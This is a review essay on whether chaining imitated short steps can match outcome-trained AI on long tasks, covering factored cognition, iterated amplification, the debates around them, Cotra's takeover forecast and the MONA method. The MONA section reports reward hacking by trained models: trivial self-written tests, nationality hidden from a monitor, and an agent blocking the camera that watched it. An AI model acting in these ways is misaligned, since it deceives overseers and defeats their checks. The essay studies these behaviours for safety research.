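# Building long tasks from short imitated steps: decomposition, chains of thought and agent scaffolds compared with outcome training

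## Imitation, outcome training and three ways of composing steps

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it. Developers train it on a very large body of mostly human writing, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit the text. This first stage produces a base model, which can already do many tasks that would take a person a few minutes, such as summarising a page, writing a short function or judging whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, is named after a shortfall in longer work: models handle single steps well, but the systems that developers build around them finish long sequences of steps much less dependably. Since about 2018 researchers have disagreed over whether composing short imitated steps can close that gap, or whether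 systems that learn from the success or failure of the whole job will do better.

Suppose a researcher spends a week reviewing the literature to find out whether iron supplements would help a certain kind of patient. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 post by Ought, the research organisation that built the literature-search assistant Elicit, describes roughly this task. The researcher specifies the question, searches for candidate papers, and checks whether each one studied similar people, whether it was a randomised trial and how biased it might be. She discards the papers that fail these checks and summarises the rest. If none remain, she broadens the question and searches again.

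### Two ways to train, and what each one needs

Imitation training means training a model to reproduce demonstrations. Next-token prediction on human text is imitation training, and so is fine-tuning (a later, smaller round of training) on worked examples. For the iron review, developers would record every search and judgement researchers make, and train the model to do the same in the same situations.

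Outcome training adjusts the model's weights according to how well the final result scores, usually through reinforcement learning. The model does the review in whatever way it can, a person or program grades the finished review, and the algorithm makes the choices that preceded high grades more likely. The model needs no demonstrations of how to do a review, but the grader must be able to tell a good review from a bad one, and the model must occasionally produce a good one.

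Demonstrations of short steps are easy to find. An abstract is a worked example of summarising, a forum reply is one of answering a question, and a person can supply another relevance judgement in a minute or two. Week-long jobs are recorded much less completely. A researcher publishes her review without the searches that found nothing or the papers she opened and dropped. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text, including research papers, as the compressed final outcome of a thought process that mostly goes unrecorded.

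Recording the process on purpose is expensive. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected 6,209 demonstrations from paid contractors for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes, for a total of about 1,550 hours, or 39 working weeks. The same labour would have produced only 39 demonstrations of a week-long literature review. *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* (2025) calls dense human annotation prohibitively expensive for tasks of days or months, and *daVinci-Agency* (2026) identifies the scarcity of realistic long-task data as the core bottleneck. *daVinci-Agency* mined chains of pull requests, the successive proposed changes through which programmers build up a shared codebase. A model trained on 239 such samples beat one trained on 66,000 others, so a few good long records can teach a model a lot. Software is unusual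 in keeping such records. For other kinds of work, companies have started to make their own. According to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), Meta told its American staff in April 2026 that it would record their clicks, keystrokes and screens.

Outcome training is also short of suitable tasks. *Tev* (2026) observes that long tasks are hard to curate and verify and that their rewards are sparse. Its own training set, presented as the first of its kind, holds 1,170 tasks. If a model almost never finishes a job correctly, sampling its attempts yields almost nothing to reward. Most jobs also have no automatic test. Code can be checked by running it, but a literature review can be bad in ways that only a specialist notices. AI companies have responded by paying professionals to write the tests. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature on this work, describes several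 hundred people on one project writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal, at several hours per item. A list like that for the iron question would give the review a kind of outcome score, though its quality would depend on how much the list left out.

### Three routes from short steps to a long task

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, solving them separately and combining the results. Factored cognition is an extreme form of this, with many small and mostly independent subtasks, each done by a worker who sees only that subtask. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a hard question, but can hand up to 100 pieces of it to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Every copy then gets 100 helpers of its own, and so on. The corresponding training plan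 is to record people doing the small subtasks, train a model to imitate them, and apply that model repeatedly.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, built part of the literature review this way. To find out whether a trial used a placebo, their program asked a language model about each paragraph of the paper separately. Each call passed only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the next stage, where a fixed rule combined the answers: "no" if any paragraph indicated that there was no placebo, otherwise "yes" if any paragraph indicated one, otherwise "no". Because the calls are separate, a misreading of paragraph 7 cannot affect the answer for paragraph 12, but the call for paragraph 12 also cannot use any information from paragraph 7.

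A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. One worker does every step in one continuous text. It notes that the first trial enrolled only pregnant women, sets that trial aside and turns to the second, with all its earlier lines still in view. Everything it has written, including dead ends and mistakes, carries forward up to the limit of the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). The model that Reppert and colleagues used had room for only 4,096 tokens, or word fragments, of prompt and reply together, which is shorter than many single papers. Windows are now far larger, but *KLong* (2026) still works on tasks too long for a standard one.

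A chain of thought is also less transparent than it looks. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, warn that the written steps do not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network. Reppert and colleagues contrast this with separate calls, where the second call can receive only the written reasoning and none of the material it would need to solve the task directly. The reasoning must then have played a part in the answer, whereas with a chain of thought nobody can be sure that it did.

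An agent scaffold is the software around a model that prompts it, runs its tools, manages its memory and may call further copies of it. WebGPT is an early, simple example. At each turn, the software shows the model a written summary containing the question, the text of the current web page and the past actions. The model replies with one command, such as to search, click, scroll or save a quotation. The software runs the command and prompts the model again with a fresh context, so the summary is the model's only memory of earlier turns. After at most 100 actions in the main evaluations, the model received the question and the saved quotations and wrote its answer from them. Each step therefore receives whatever the scaffold has written down and whatever the tools return. For the iron review, this might be a file of notes and a table of included studies. Scaffolds can easily include the other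 two routes, since each turn can contain a chain of thought and can delegate subtasks to isolated copies of the model.

### From process-based to outcome-based systems

The three routes don't determine how the worker learned its job. To describe that, Ought proposed a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based systems. Developers build process-based systems on task decompositions that people can understand, and supervise the reasoning steps directly. They optimise outcome-based systems end to end against the final result. Ought favoured process-based systems, partly because many important long tasks never yield a usable outcome.

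Its search-engine example covers designs ranging from outcome-based to process-based. An outcome-based engine turns documents and queries into lists of numbers and tunes a neural network until users rate the retrieved documents highly, without anyone needing to know why a document ranks where it does. A process-based engine starts from an account of what makes a result good. It breaks "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller questions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and trains a small network to answer each. An engine in between keeps those smaller questions but uses user ratings to set the weight of each one.

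Having named parts does not by itself make a system process-based. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games, contains a network that looks like a model of the world. Ought points out that this network need not describe the world in a form a person could read, because training tuned all the networks jointly for reward.

The spectrum also differs from the distinction between imitation and reinforcement learning, because process-based supervision can use either. In process-based supervision, each step is judged by whether it looks right to an overseer, regardless of how the whole task turned out, and a developer can use those judgements as rewards. Uesato and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning this way, using step-by-step judgements learned from human annotators. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* distinguishes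 outcome from process supervision by whether feedback applies to the final result or to each step in a chain of thought.

Question-answering systems are harder to classify as process-based or outcome-based. A process-based version trains separate networks to write search queries, pick extracts and condense them, each from human demonstrations or feedback. Nakano and colleagues trained the best WebGPT model to copy human browsing, command by command. Ratings played a role only afterwards, when a second model picked the best of 64 finished answers. This model is a bad fit for Ought's classification, which placed WebGPT between process-based and outcome-based systems on the grounds that it learned whatever search strategies led to highly rated answers instead of imitating human queries.

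### Where outcome information gets in

WebGPT is a typical example of a system that appears to rely entirely on imitation but gets part of its performance from information about outcomes. That information can enter a system in three places.

Nakano and colleagues also trained a version of WebGPT with reinforcement learning. They started from the model that copied human browsing, scored each finished answer with a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer), and adjusted the weights to raise the scores. Human judges preferred this version to the one trained only by imitation 58% of the time.

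Information about outcomes can enter at run time, through a checker that selects among attempts. Best-of-64 selection did not change the imitative model's weights. The model answered each question 64 times, and the system returned the answer that the same reward model ranked highest. Judges preferred the result to a single imitative answer 68% of the time, a bigger gain than reinforcement learning gave. The checker need not be a learned model; for code, it can be a set of tests. Majority voting is different because it uses no information beyond the attempts themselves.

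Outcome training can also influence a model through a teacher. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another model or of a larger composed system. If outcome training shaped the teacher, the student gets some of the benefit without being trained on a reward itself. In robotics, *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) trains specialists by reinforcement learning and distills them into one general control network. *SCAD* (2026) lists a variant of distillation beside reinforcement learning as a standard way to train agents for long tasks. In this variant, the teacher supervises the student in situations that the student itself has reached.

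The teacher is the easiest of these to overlook, because the student's training can be ordinary next-token prediction. Ruan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out the missing reasoning behind passages of mathematical web text, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the passages with that reasoning inserted. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 5.7% for the same model trained on the raw text. Whatever shaped GPT-4o-mini's reasoning could therefore influence the small model through text alone. A web corpus that contains the writing of outcome-trained models can have the same effect, so knowing that a model was trained only to predict text is weaker evidence than it was in 2020 that outcome training had no influence on it.

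The people who design a system also bring in some outcome information. Reppert and colleagues improved their decomposition by running it on papers with known answers, finding the step that failed and rewriting it. Accuracy on the placebo question rose from 71% to 98% on held-out papers, mostly without retraining. Human demonstrators also learned their skills partly from outcomes. If all of this counted, no system would be pure imitation, so it seems sensible to reserve the term "outcome information" for what enters through the weights, the checker or the teacher, while remembering that designers may also have used outcomes to tune the scaffold.

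### Expert iteration

Expert iteration, a common method, looks like imitation at every step but works as outcome training. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) set it out for board games. A slow "expert", typically a search through possible moves guided by a neural network, finds better moves than the network would choose unaided. The network, as "apprentice", learns to imitate those moves, and the improved network then guides the next search. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses essentially the same definition, in which the expert improves decisions in individual situations and the apprentice generalises them.

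With language models, the search is often just repeated attempts. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the model sees a handful of worked examples, then writes a chain of thought and an answer for each problem in a large set. The developers keep only the chains that ended in the right answer, fine-tune the original model on them, and repeat with the new model. *BrowserAgent* (2025) applies the same idea, under the name rejection sampling fine-tuning, to an agent that browses the web.

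The fine-tuning step is plain imitation. The filter is what makes it outcome training, and a short derivation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows how. Let $R$ be 1 when an attempt $\tau$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model that produced the attempts, and let $\pi$ be the model in training. The success rate that reinforcement learning tries to raise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(\tau)\log \pi(\tau)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

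The inequality holds because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$. Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the ordinary imitation objective applied only to successful attempts, so training a model to imitate its own successes raises a lower bound on its success rate. The bound equals the true success rate when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ agree and can loosen as they diverge, which is one reason to collect fresh attempts in each round.

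Expert iteration uses a checker during training and stores the result in the weights. If a different model then learns from the saved successes, it is learning from a teacher's demonstrations. Uesato and colleagues class expert iteration as reinforcement learning, but note that the boundary between it and imitation of outcome-filtered reasoning is blurred. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats it as supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward. Under either label, this report counts it as outcome training because the attempts are filtered by how they came out.

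Few agents are trained only by imitation or only on outcomes. According to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026), training usually starts with a warm-up on demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning. KLong follows this order, cutting long demonstrations into pieces for the imitation stage and then giving the model longer and longer time limits in the reinforcement learning stage.

### What it means to match

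To say that composed imitation "matches" outcome training can mean three things, and they come apart easily.

Matching another system can mean equal accuracy, where both get the same share of a set of tasks right. Uesato and colleagues found nearly equal accuracy on school mathematics problems. A model that imitated human-written solutions got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, and a model trained by expert iteration on final answers alone got 23.5% wrong. But among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a faulty step in 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained model and 19.8% of those from the other. These figures are noisy and their ranges overlap, but they suggest that two systems can be equally accurate and still reach their answers differently.

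It can mean equal resources, including human-written data and compute at run time. In that same comparison, imitation needed hundreds of tokens of human-written solution per problem, while expert iteration needed only the answer, which was one to four tokens. At run time, outcome-based methods may need more than imitation does. WebGPT's best-of-64 selection gained more than reinforcement learning did, but it required 64 attempts for every question.

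It can also mean equal reach, which is being able to do the same tasks at all, however many attempts that takes. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. Reach limits expert iteration because failed attempts contribute nothing, and Zelikman and colleagues report that their loop stops improving once the model fails to solve any new training problems. They got further by showing the model the correct answer and having it reason backwards. More demonstrations don't always extend reach. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, a robot trained only on human demonstrations never managed a two-armed peg insertion, whether it had 50 demonstrations or 300, though 30 trials per setting could have missed a success rate of a few per cent.

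A system's reach also includes the length of the tasks it can complete. Step accuracy is the probability that a system does one step correctly. Horizon length is the number of steps it can complete without error at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizon measures task length by the time a skilled person would need, rather than by the number of steps. A system may be very accurate on individual judgements in the iron review and still have too short a horizon to finish it.

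Published claims do not always make clear which sense they mean. *Tev* reports that its 27-billion-parameter model matches GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on a set of computing and mathematical science tasks, but the figure is for pass@5, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A user with a reliable checker can turn that result into accuracy by running five attempts and keeping one that passes, but this does not help a user who wants a literature review and cannot tell which of the five is sound.

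## What was expected between 2018 and 2023, and why

Much of the early work on composing imitated steps came from researchers who feared that outcome training would produce AI systems nobody could control. They hoped that a system made of steps people understood would be easier to trust. Developers would use such a system only if it also worked well, so the case for composition needed four premises:

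1. Many important long tasks yield no usable outcome data.
2. People can split those tasks into short steps that they know how to demonstrate or judge.
3. A model can learn to imitate the composed system, and developers can repeat this until the model does far more than its first demonstrators could.
4. The result comes close enough to an outcome-trained system in capability and cost that developers will accept the difference.

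### Iterated amplification

In May 2018, Ought presented factored cognition as a research programme for automating deliberation. In principle, a tree of workers who delegate subquestions to one another can carry out any algorithm, because the workers can follow the rules of a programming language line by line. Ought concluded that if the tree failed on a problem, the difficulty would be finding the right program through short pieces of work.

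These trees could be enormous. One of Ought's examples worked out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases, which was impractical to do in full. Ought accepted this because it planned to train a model to give the tree's answers without building the tree.

Iterated amplification is a procedure for doing that. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described it for a human expert, H, and a model, X, that starts out answering at random:

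1. H receives a question and poses subquestions. Copies of X answer them, and H combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, so that H doesn't have to work on every training question.
3. This imitation of H, helped by copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to predict those answers from the questions alone, and the improved X replaces the old one in step 1.

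At first, X can learn to answer only the questions that H answers without help. Once X can answer those, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns to answer next. Each round can add a level to the tree, although nobody ever runs more than one level at a time.

The procedure resembles expert iteration, with H and its helpers as the expert and X as the apprentice, except that expert iteration needs an external score, such as who won the game. Here the only standard for a good answer is how H divides questions and combines answers, so training uses no information about outcomes.

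Christiano and his co-authors tested the procedure on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in the role of H. In one problem, X received a permutation σ, a rule that rearranges 64 items, and had to find where an item x ends up after many applications. H needs to know only how to halve the number of applications. For 13 applications, it asks X where x ends up after six, takes X's answer and asks where that ends up after another six, then looks up the last move itself.

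X learned all five problems, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on correct answers, and with about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposition algorithm, depending on the problem. If something similar holds for real work, experts could supply the modest number of decompositions needed, even though they could never supply enough finished solutions.

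The experiment supports the premise about repeated imitation, at least where answers are clear-cut. Errors accumulated a little, because X was always less accurate than the team it imitated and each new level relied on several of X's answers from the level below. The losses stayed small enough for learning to continue. Christiano and colleagues said explicitly that their experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split real tasks, since an algorithm did all the splitting.

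The trained model, X, learns only which answers go with which questions, so it may solve a problem as a whole that H solved in pieces. It therefore takes much less compute to run than the tree, but it loses some of the transparency that made decomposition attractive. Its training signal still comes from steps people endorsed.

### Tasks without usable outcomes

The premise that outcome data are missing is most plausible for very slow tasks. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where each data point on long-term results takes ten years to arrive. Ought added multi-decade forecasting, government policy and AI safety research. Outcome data are plentiful, however, for tasks such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. If outcome training were the only method that worked, AI would improve fastest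 at these tasks, but Ought also wanted it to be useful for planning and policy.

When developers lack outcome data, they can train on a substitute that they can measure now. A business adviser could learn from quarterly returns, or a transit planner from passenger ratings. Ought worried that a sufficiently capable system would find ways to raise the measurement without doing the job, by compromising the sensors or corrupting the institutions that produce it. Good evaluations would then stop indicating good results at a point when people could no longer tell the difference.

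The premise is weaker for tasks that take a few days or weeks. A specialist can grade a finished literature review without waiting ten years, and companies now pay specialists to write down how to grade such work. But the grade measures how good the review looks to the grader, so gaming is again a concern.

Ought conceded that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric. A developer can start from a working decomposition, measure how well the whole system performs, and adjust every part to raise that score, which should end up at least as high as it started. The parts gradually stop doing the jobs their designers gave them, though, and nobody can interpret them separately any more. This argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be or whether a higher score means better work.

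Past experience also seemed to favour outcome training. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with structured systems and later replaced them with end-to-end ones. Ought called this an instance of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's phrase for the tendency of general methods that use more computation to beat methods built on human knowledge.

Ought thought a process-based system could stay that way by examining every proposed change to itself and rejecting those that raised a metric by making its parts unintelligible. This would protect only one system at a time, and Ought admitted that it looked like a much narrower route than the one towards outcome-based systems. It also depends on the owner keeping the safeguard while competitors do without it. Still, Ought thought the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were *largely*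 process-based when AI became powerful enough to transform the economy.

### Ideas that may not split into short steps

Imitating people seems to limit a model to what people can do, and iterated amplification partly gets around this by having the model imitate a large team of copies of itself, coordinated by a person, instead of one person. The limit then becomes what a huge organisation could achieve if its members worked only in short stretches. Ought had particular doubts about problems like those halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who solves one has spent weeks building up concepts, and it was not clear how workers with 15 minutes each could replace that.

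Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same point in a 2018 critique of Christiano's approach. As he understood it, each simulated worker would run for only a day, because nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. He asked how a succession of workers who knew arithmetic and could learn algebra by evening would invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using information about curvature, without computing the full table of second derivatives. Yudkowsky chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design.

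Yudkowsky's objection applied to safety as well as ability. He argued that the workers might blindly carry out the steps of a larger program that understood the mathematics, like clerks passing slips of paper according to a rulebook. Their good intentions would then have no influence on what the program did, since none of them could tell whether it was using the mathematics for good or ill.

He also doubted that repetition could keep improving a system that had no outside measure of success. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could learn from searches over possible moves because the rules of Go determine who wins. Suppose instead that a network plays slightly better the longer it runs, up to a point. Training a second network to go straight to the first one's later conclusions saves time, but it can't improve either network's play beyond that point.

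Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time. He offered no decomposition for the Hessian-free example, but he thought composed systems could do things that looked harder to him. He suggested that the two of them find simple tasks on which they expected different results and run the experiment.

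That reply did not settle the premise about splitting tasks, but it made a disagreement between intuitions testable. The most informative tests would use problems that require new concepts, since nobody disputed that arithmetic can be decomposed.

Yudkowsky was more sympathetic to imitation itself. If developers reward a program for solving Rubik's cubes, they can check that it solves them, but they can't easily check whether it also does something else, such as secretly sending phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem. However, exact imitation is harder than equal performance. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one that an expert couldn't distinguish from him. Christiano agreed that nobody should count on perfect imitation. He also set a strict standard for speed, saying that even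 a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach.

### The cost of judging steps in advance

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different objection, about how much an overseer can know. He examined a version of process-based supervision put forward by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In this version, an AI thinks inside a sealed environment and then proposes an action, such as sending an email. An auditor sometimes scores the proposed action before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to the proposal.

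Byrnes agreed that this would avoid one danger, in which an AI quietly gains money or influence, does better at its task as a result, and so learns to seek more of them. But he expected the loss of capability to be very large, possibly so large that the AI could do nothing significant.

In one of his examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be the right question, but the auditor hasn't worked through the design and would have to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar but useless proposals. In the extreme case, a good audit would mean redoing much of the project.

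Requests for information are even harder to judge. If the AI proposes buying a $225 laser safety standard, saying it is unsure about a rule, the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure or has learned that such requests score well. An auditor may also reject a brilliant action that makes no sense to people beforehand. The standard example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players.

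In these examples, only the auditor's approval guides the AI. A model that already imitates engineers will mostly propose what engineers would propose, so the auditor has the easier job of ranking a few sensible options. Byrnes allowed for this. He assumed that advanced AI would learn mainly by reinforcement, warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models, and thought the penalty for systems of the time might be zero or even negative. But his point about context should matter more as tasks get longer, because the auditor will have missed more of the work.

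### Cotra's forecast

Forecasters could also predict the use of reinforcement learning by asking what developers already knew how to do and would want next. In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagined a company called Magma that trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research using an ordinary computer. Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person would do at the keyboard. Finally, Magma uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, from games and mathematics to software and business advice.

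Every technique in Cotra's "baseline" plan had already helped to train leading AI systems, so the plan required more data, computation and money but nothing fundamentally new. Cotra left out advanced forms of amplification because nobody had yet used them to train a leading model. Imitation would bring Alex to roughly human behaviour. A company trying to build the most powerful system it could would also want breakthroughs that people couldn't anticipate, so it would add tasks that rewarded long-range planning and unexpected solutions.

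In Cotra's story, Alex's score for business advice could depend both on how sensible the advice sounded and on how well things went when people followed it. This adds some judgement of actions to outcome training, and Cotra expected the combination to lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific precautions.

She forecast the easiest path if companies raced ahead and the method kept working at larger scale, which she assumed for the sake of argument. She mainly expected slower progress with more specialised models. The most convincing part of her forecast is the step from imitation to reinforcement learning. It fits well with Ought's concession, because if end-to-end training can improve almost any metric, companies that compete on metrics have a strong reason to use it. Neither argument shows how far imitation would fall behind.

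### The 2023 exchange over language model agents

By 2023, programmers were building scaffolds such as AutoGPT, which pursues a goal by repeatedly prompting a language model. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) thought that such agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI.

AutoGPT takes steps that a person would rate highly given the goal, so the model's guesses about what people would accept affect every action. Nobody has to reduce the goal to a number, which lowers the risk of reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. A good scaffold also gets more out of a weaker model. This matters for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims, because Christiano thought the danger grew with the complexity of whatever developers optimised end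 to end. When the parts of a system exchange information in a form people can read, it is easier to see what it is doing and to intervene.

All of this depends on agents continuing to be made of understandable parts. Christiano acknowledged that research on such agents would be of little use for systems optimised end to end, where he expected the bitter lesson to apply strongly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that agents were unlikely to stay that way. He thought more end-to-end training in complicated environments was the fastest route to capable agents, and that it would produce systems that were hard to audit. He also doubted that decomposition was helping even then. He said that AutoGPT did not really work, and that he knew of no fair example in which handing subproblems to separate processes beat good prompting.

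Another commenter suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had removed parts of its scaffold one at a time and found that they mattered. The commenter added that training is expensive, so for many tasks somebody would assemble a passable scaffold before anyone trained an agent. Habryka accepted Voyager as a good example but wondered whether outsiders built elaborate scaffolds mainly because they couldn't train the models. He guessed that OpenAI would rely on reinforcement learning and add only a little scaffolding.

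Christiano's view was that AI was moving strongly towards imitating human cognitive steps and composing them. Models did much better when they reasoned at length, and he attributed this almost entirely to copying human chains of thought. He made several predictions:

- The gap between immediate answers and answers that used chains of thought, tools or decomposition would keep growing.
- There was a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context, as in factored cognition, would obviously help by about as much as chains of thought did.
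- End-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference to performance, probably smaller than that of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.
- Models trained end to end would still reason in steps that looked understandable, split tasks into understandable pieces and use tools through human interfaces.

Habryka expected end-to-end training to make a big difference. He also expected chains of thought to become less faithful to the model's real reasoning, and thought that more end-to-end training would make the code that models write for subproblems harder to read. He was right that developers would do more reinforcement learning on long tasks, but that doesn't settle the two men's disagreement about how much ability it would add.

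### Distilling composed reasoning with process-based reinforcement learning

Another participant in the discussion argued that all of an AI's superhuman ability should come from chains of thought and decomposition, rather than from reinforcement learning. Christiano guessed that this would not be competitive and proposed a middle option.

In the iron review example, the model must choose its next search. If it has time, it can improve on its first idea by writing out its reasoning and sending subquestions to copies of itself. Developers would like it to make equally good choices quickly. They could train it to reproduce the result of the slow reasoning, which is distillation by imitation.

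In process-based reinforcement learning, the model proposes a search and an overseer scores the proposal. The score never depends on whether the search finds useful papers. The overseer can take its time too, reading a justification, following a debate about the proposal or consulting AI assistants. Training makes highly scored proposals more likely, and the improved model can then help with the next round of slow reasoning.

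Christiano preferred training on scores to imitation because he thought the imitation objective damaged performance and produced artefacts. Yudkowsky's Shusaku example suggests why. A model that must reproduce its teacher's exact output uses capacity on details that don't matter, whereas a model trained on scores can give any good answer it is able to produce.

Christiano estimated that process-based reinforcement learning might cut the probability of "deal-breaking uncompetitiveness" by 30%, compared with distillation by imitation alone. He gave no starting figure, but a probability of 60%, for example, would fall to 42%. The estimate is a rough guess and a fairly modest one. He still saw a good chance that the method would fall short, in which case developers would need new techniques or some careful use of outcomes.

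The other participant preferred enlarging a pure imitator to changing its objective. Christiano favoured smaller models with process-based rewards. He also doubted that a ban on reinforcement learning would prevent outcome optimisation, because developers could still achieve it through expert iteration, or by having a system search for actions that another model predicts will earn a high reward.

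### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) made this idea precise and tested it. It combines "myopic optimization", in which training optimizes only one step ahead, with "non-myopic approval", in which an overseer judges how useful that step will be later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the model to choose the action $a$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises

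$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[v(s_{i+1})\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $v$ is the total reward expected from the next situation onwards. MONA removes the second term and adds the overseer's approval, $r^A$:

$$r(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

All foresight in the training signal must now come from the overseer. The overseer may use elaborate methods, but must not look at what the action led to.

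In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote tests for a solution and then wrote the solution. Its reward depended partly on passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, easy tests led to reward at the next step, so the model learned to write them. For a problem about removing repeated items from a list, it tested only the empty list, and then submitted a program that always returned an empty list. Under MONA, the reward for passing did not reinforce the earlier step of writing the tests. That step was rewarded according to whether the tests themselves were approved, and the model did not learn to write easy tests.

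In a second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan. The applicant's nationality helped predict repayment, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in the rewritten text and use it for the decision, and MONA prevented this. The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent scores by moving a block. An ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera that watched it and then scored twice, but the MONA agent did not.

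Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack *multi-step* when it needs at least two steps that achieve nothing separately. MONA does not help when a single action can deceive the overseer, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Approval based on noisy foresight could still work well, but when they let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return. Heath (2026) rebuilt the grid world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* to study how MONA's protection depends on the way the approval signal is constructed.

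These experiments are good evidence that cutting the link to later rewards removes a particular incentive, but much weaker evidence about competitiveness. Both experiments with language models had only two steps, and the longer experiment used a toy world, so an overseer could follow everything that mattered. That would be much harder with Byrnes's airplane designer, who is hundreds of decisions into a project.

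Farquhar and colleagues expected that a MONA agent would not learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, but would also miss excellent ones, such as another move like AlphaGo's move 37. In January 2025 they advised against training the systems of the day with MONA, because the dangers it guards against were still limited.

### What each side's argument predicts

Most of these disagreements lead to different expectations about measurable results. Christiano expected even outcome-trained models to break tasks into understandable pieces, so readable steps don't show which kind of training gave an agent its ability. The following comparisons are better tests.

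| What to measure | If composing imitated steps is enough | If long tasks need outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems split among workers who each see only one part | Teams succeed even when a problem requires new concepts | Teams succeed on procedural problems and stall on those that take a person weeks to understand |
| Accuracy as the number of imitated steps grows | Errors stay small, or other steps catch them | Errors build up until long tasks fail |
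| The same starting model with and without outcome training | Outcome training adds little | Outcome training adds a lot, especially on longer tasks |
| Different scaffolds around the same model | Better decomposition brings large gains, which persist as models improve | Gains shrink as training builds the same skills into the model |
| Rewards for approved steps compared with rewards for final results | Performance is similar at similar cost | Approved steps fall behind, most of all where the overseer lacks context |

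## Mathematical results on chains of imitated steps

How far a chain of imitated steps can go is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model does each step correctly with probability $p$, whatever happened before. It then completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

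At a 50% success rate, a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 has a horizon length of 69 steps, and one with 0.999 has 693. A test of single steps would barely separate the two models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to argue that tiny gains on short tests can mean large gains on long tasks. When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Horizons are much shorter at a 90% success rate, about 10 and 105 steps for the same two models.

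### Where the simple formula breaks down

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that nothing ever repairs one.

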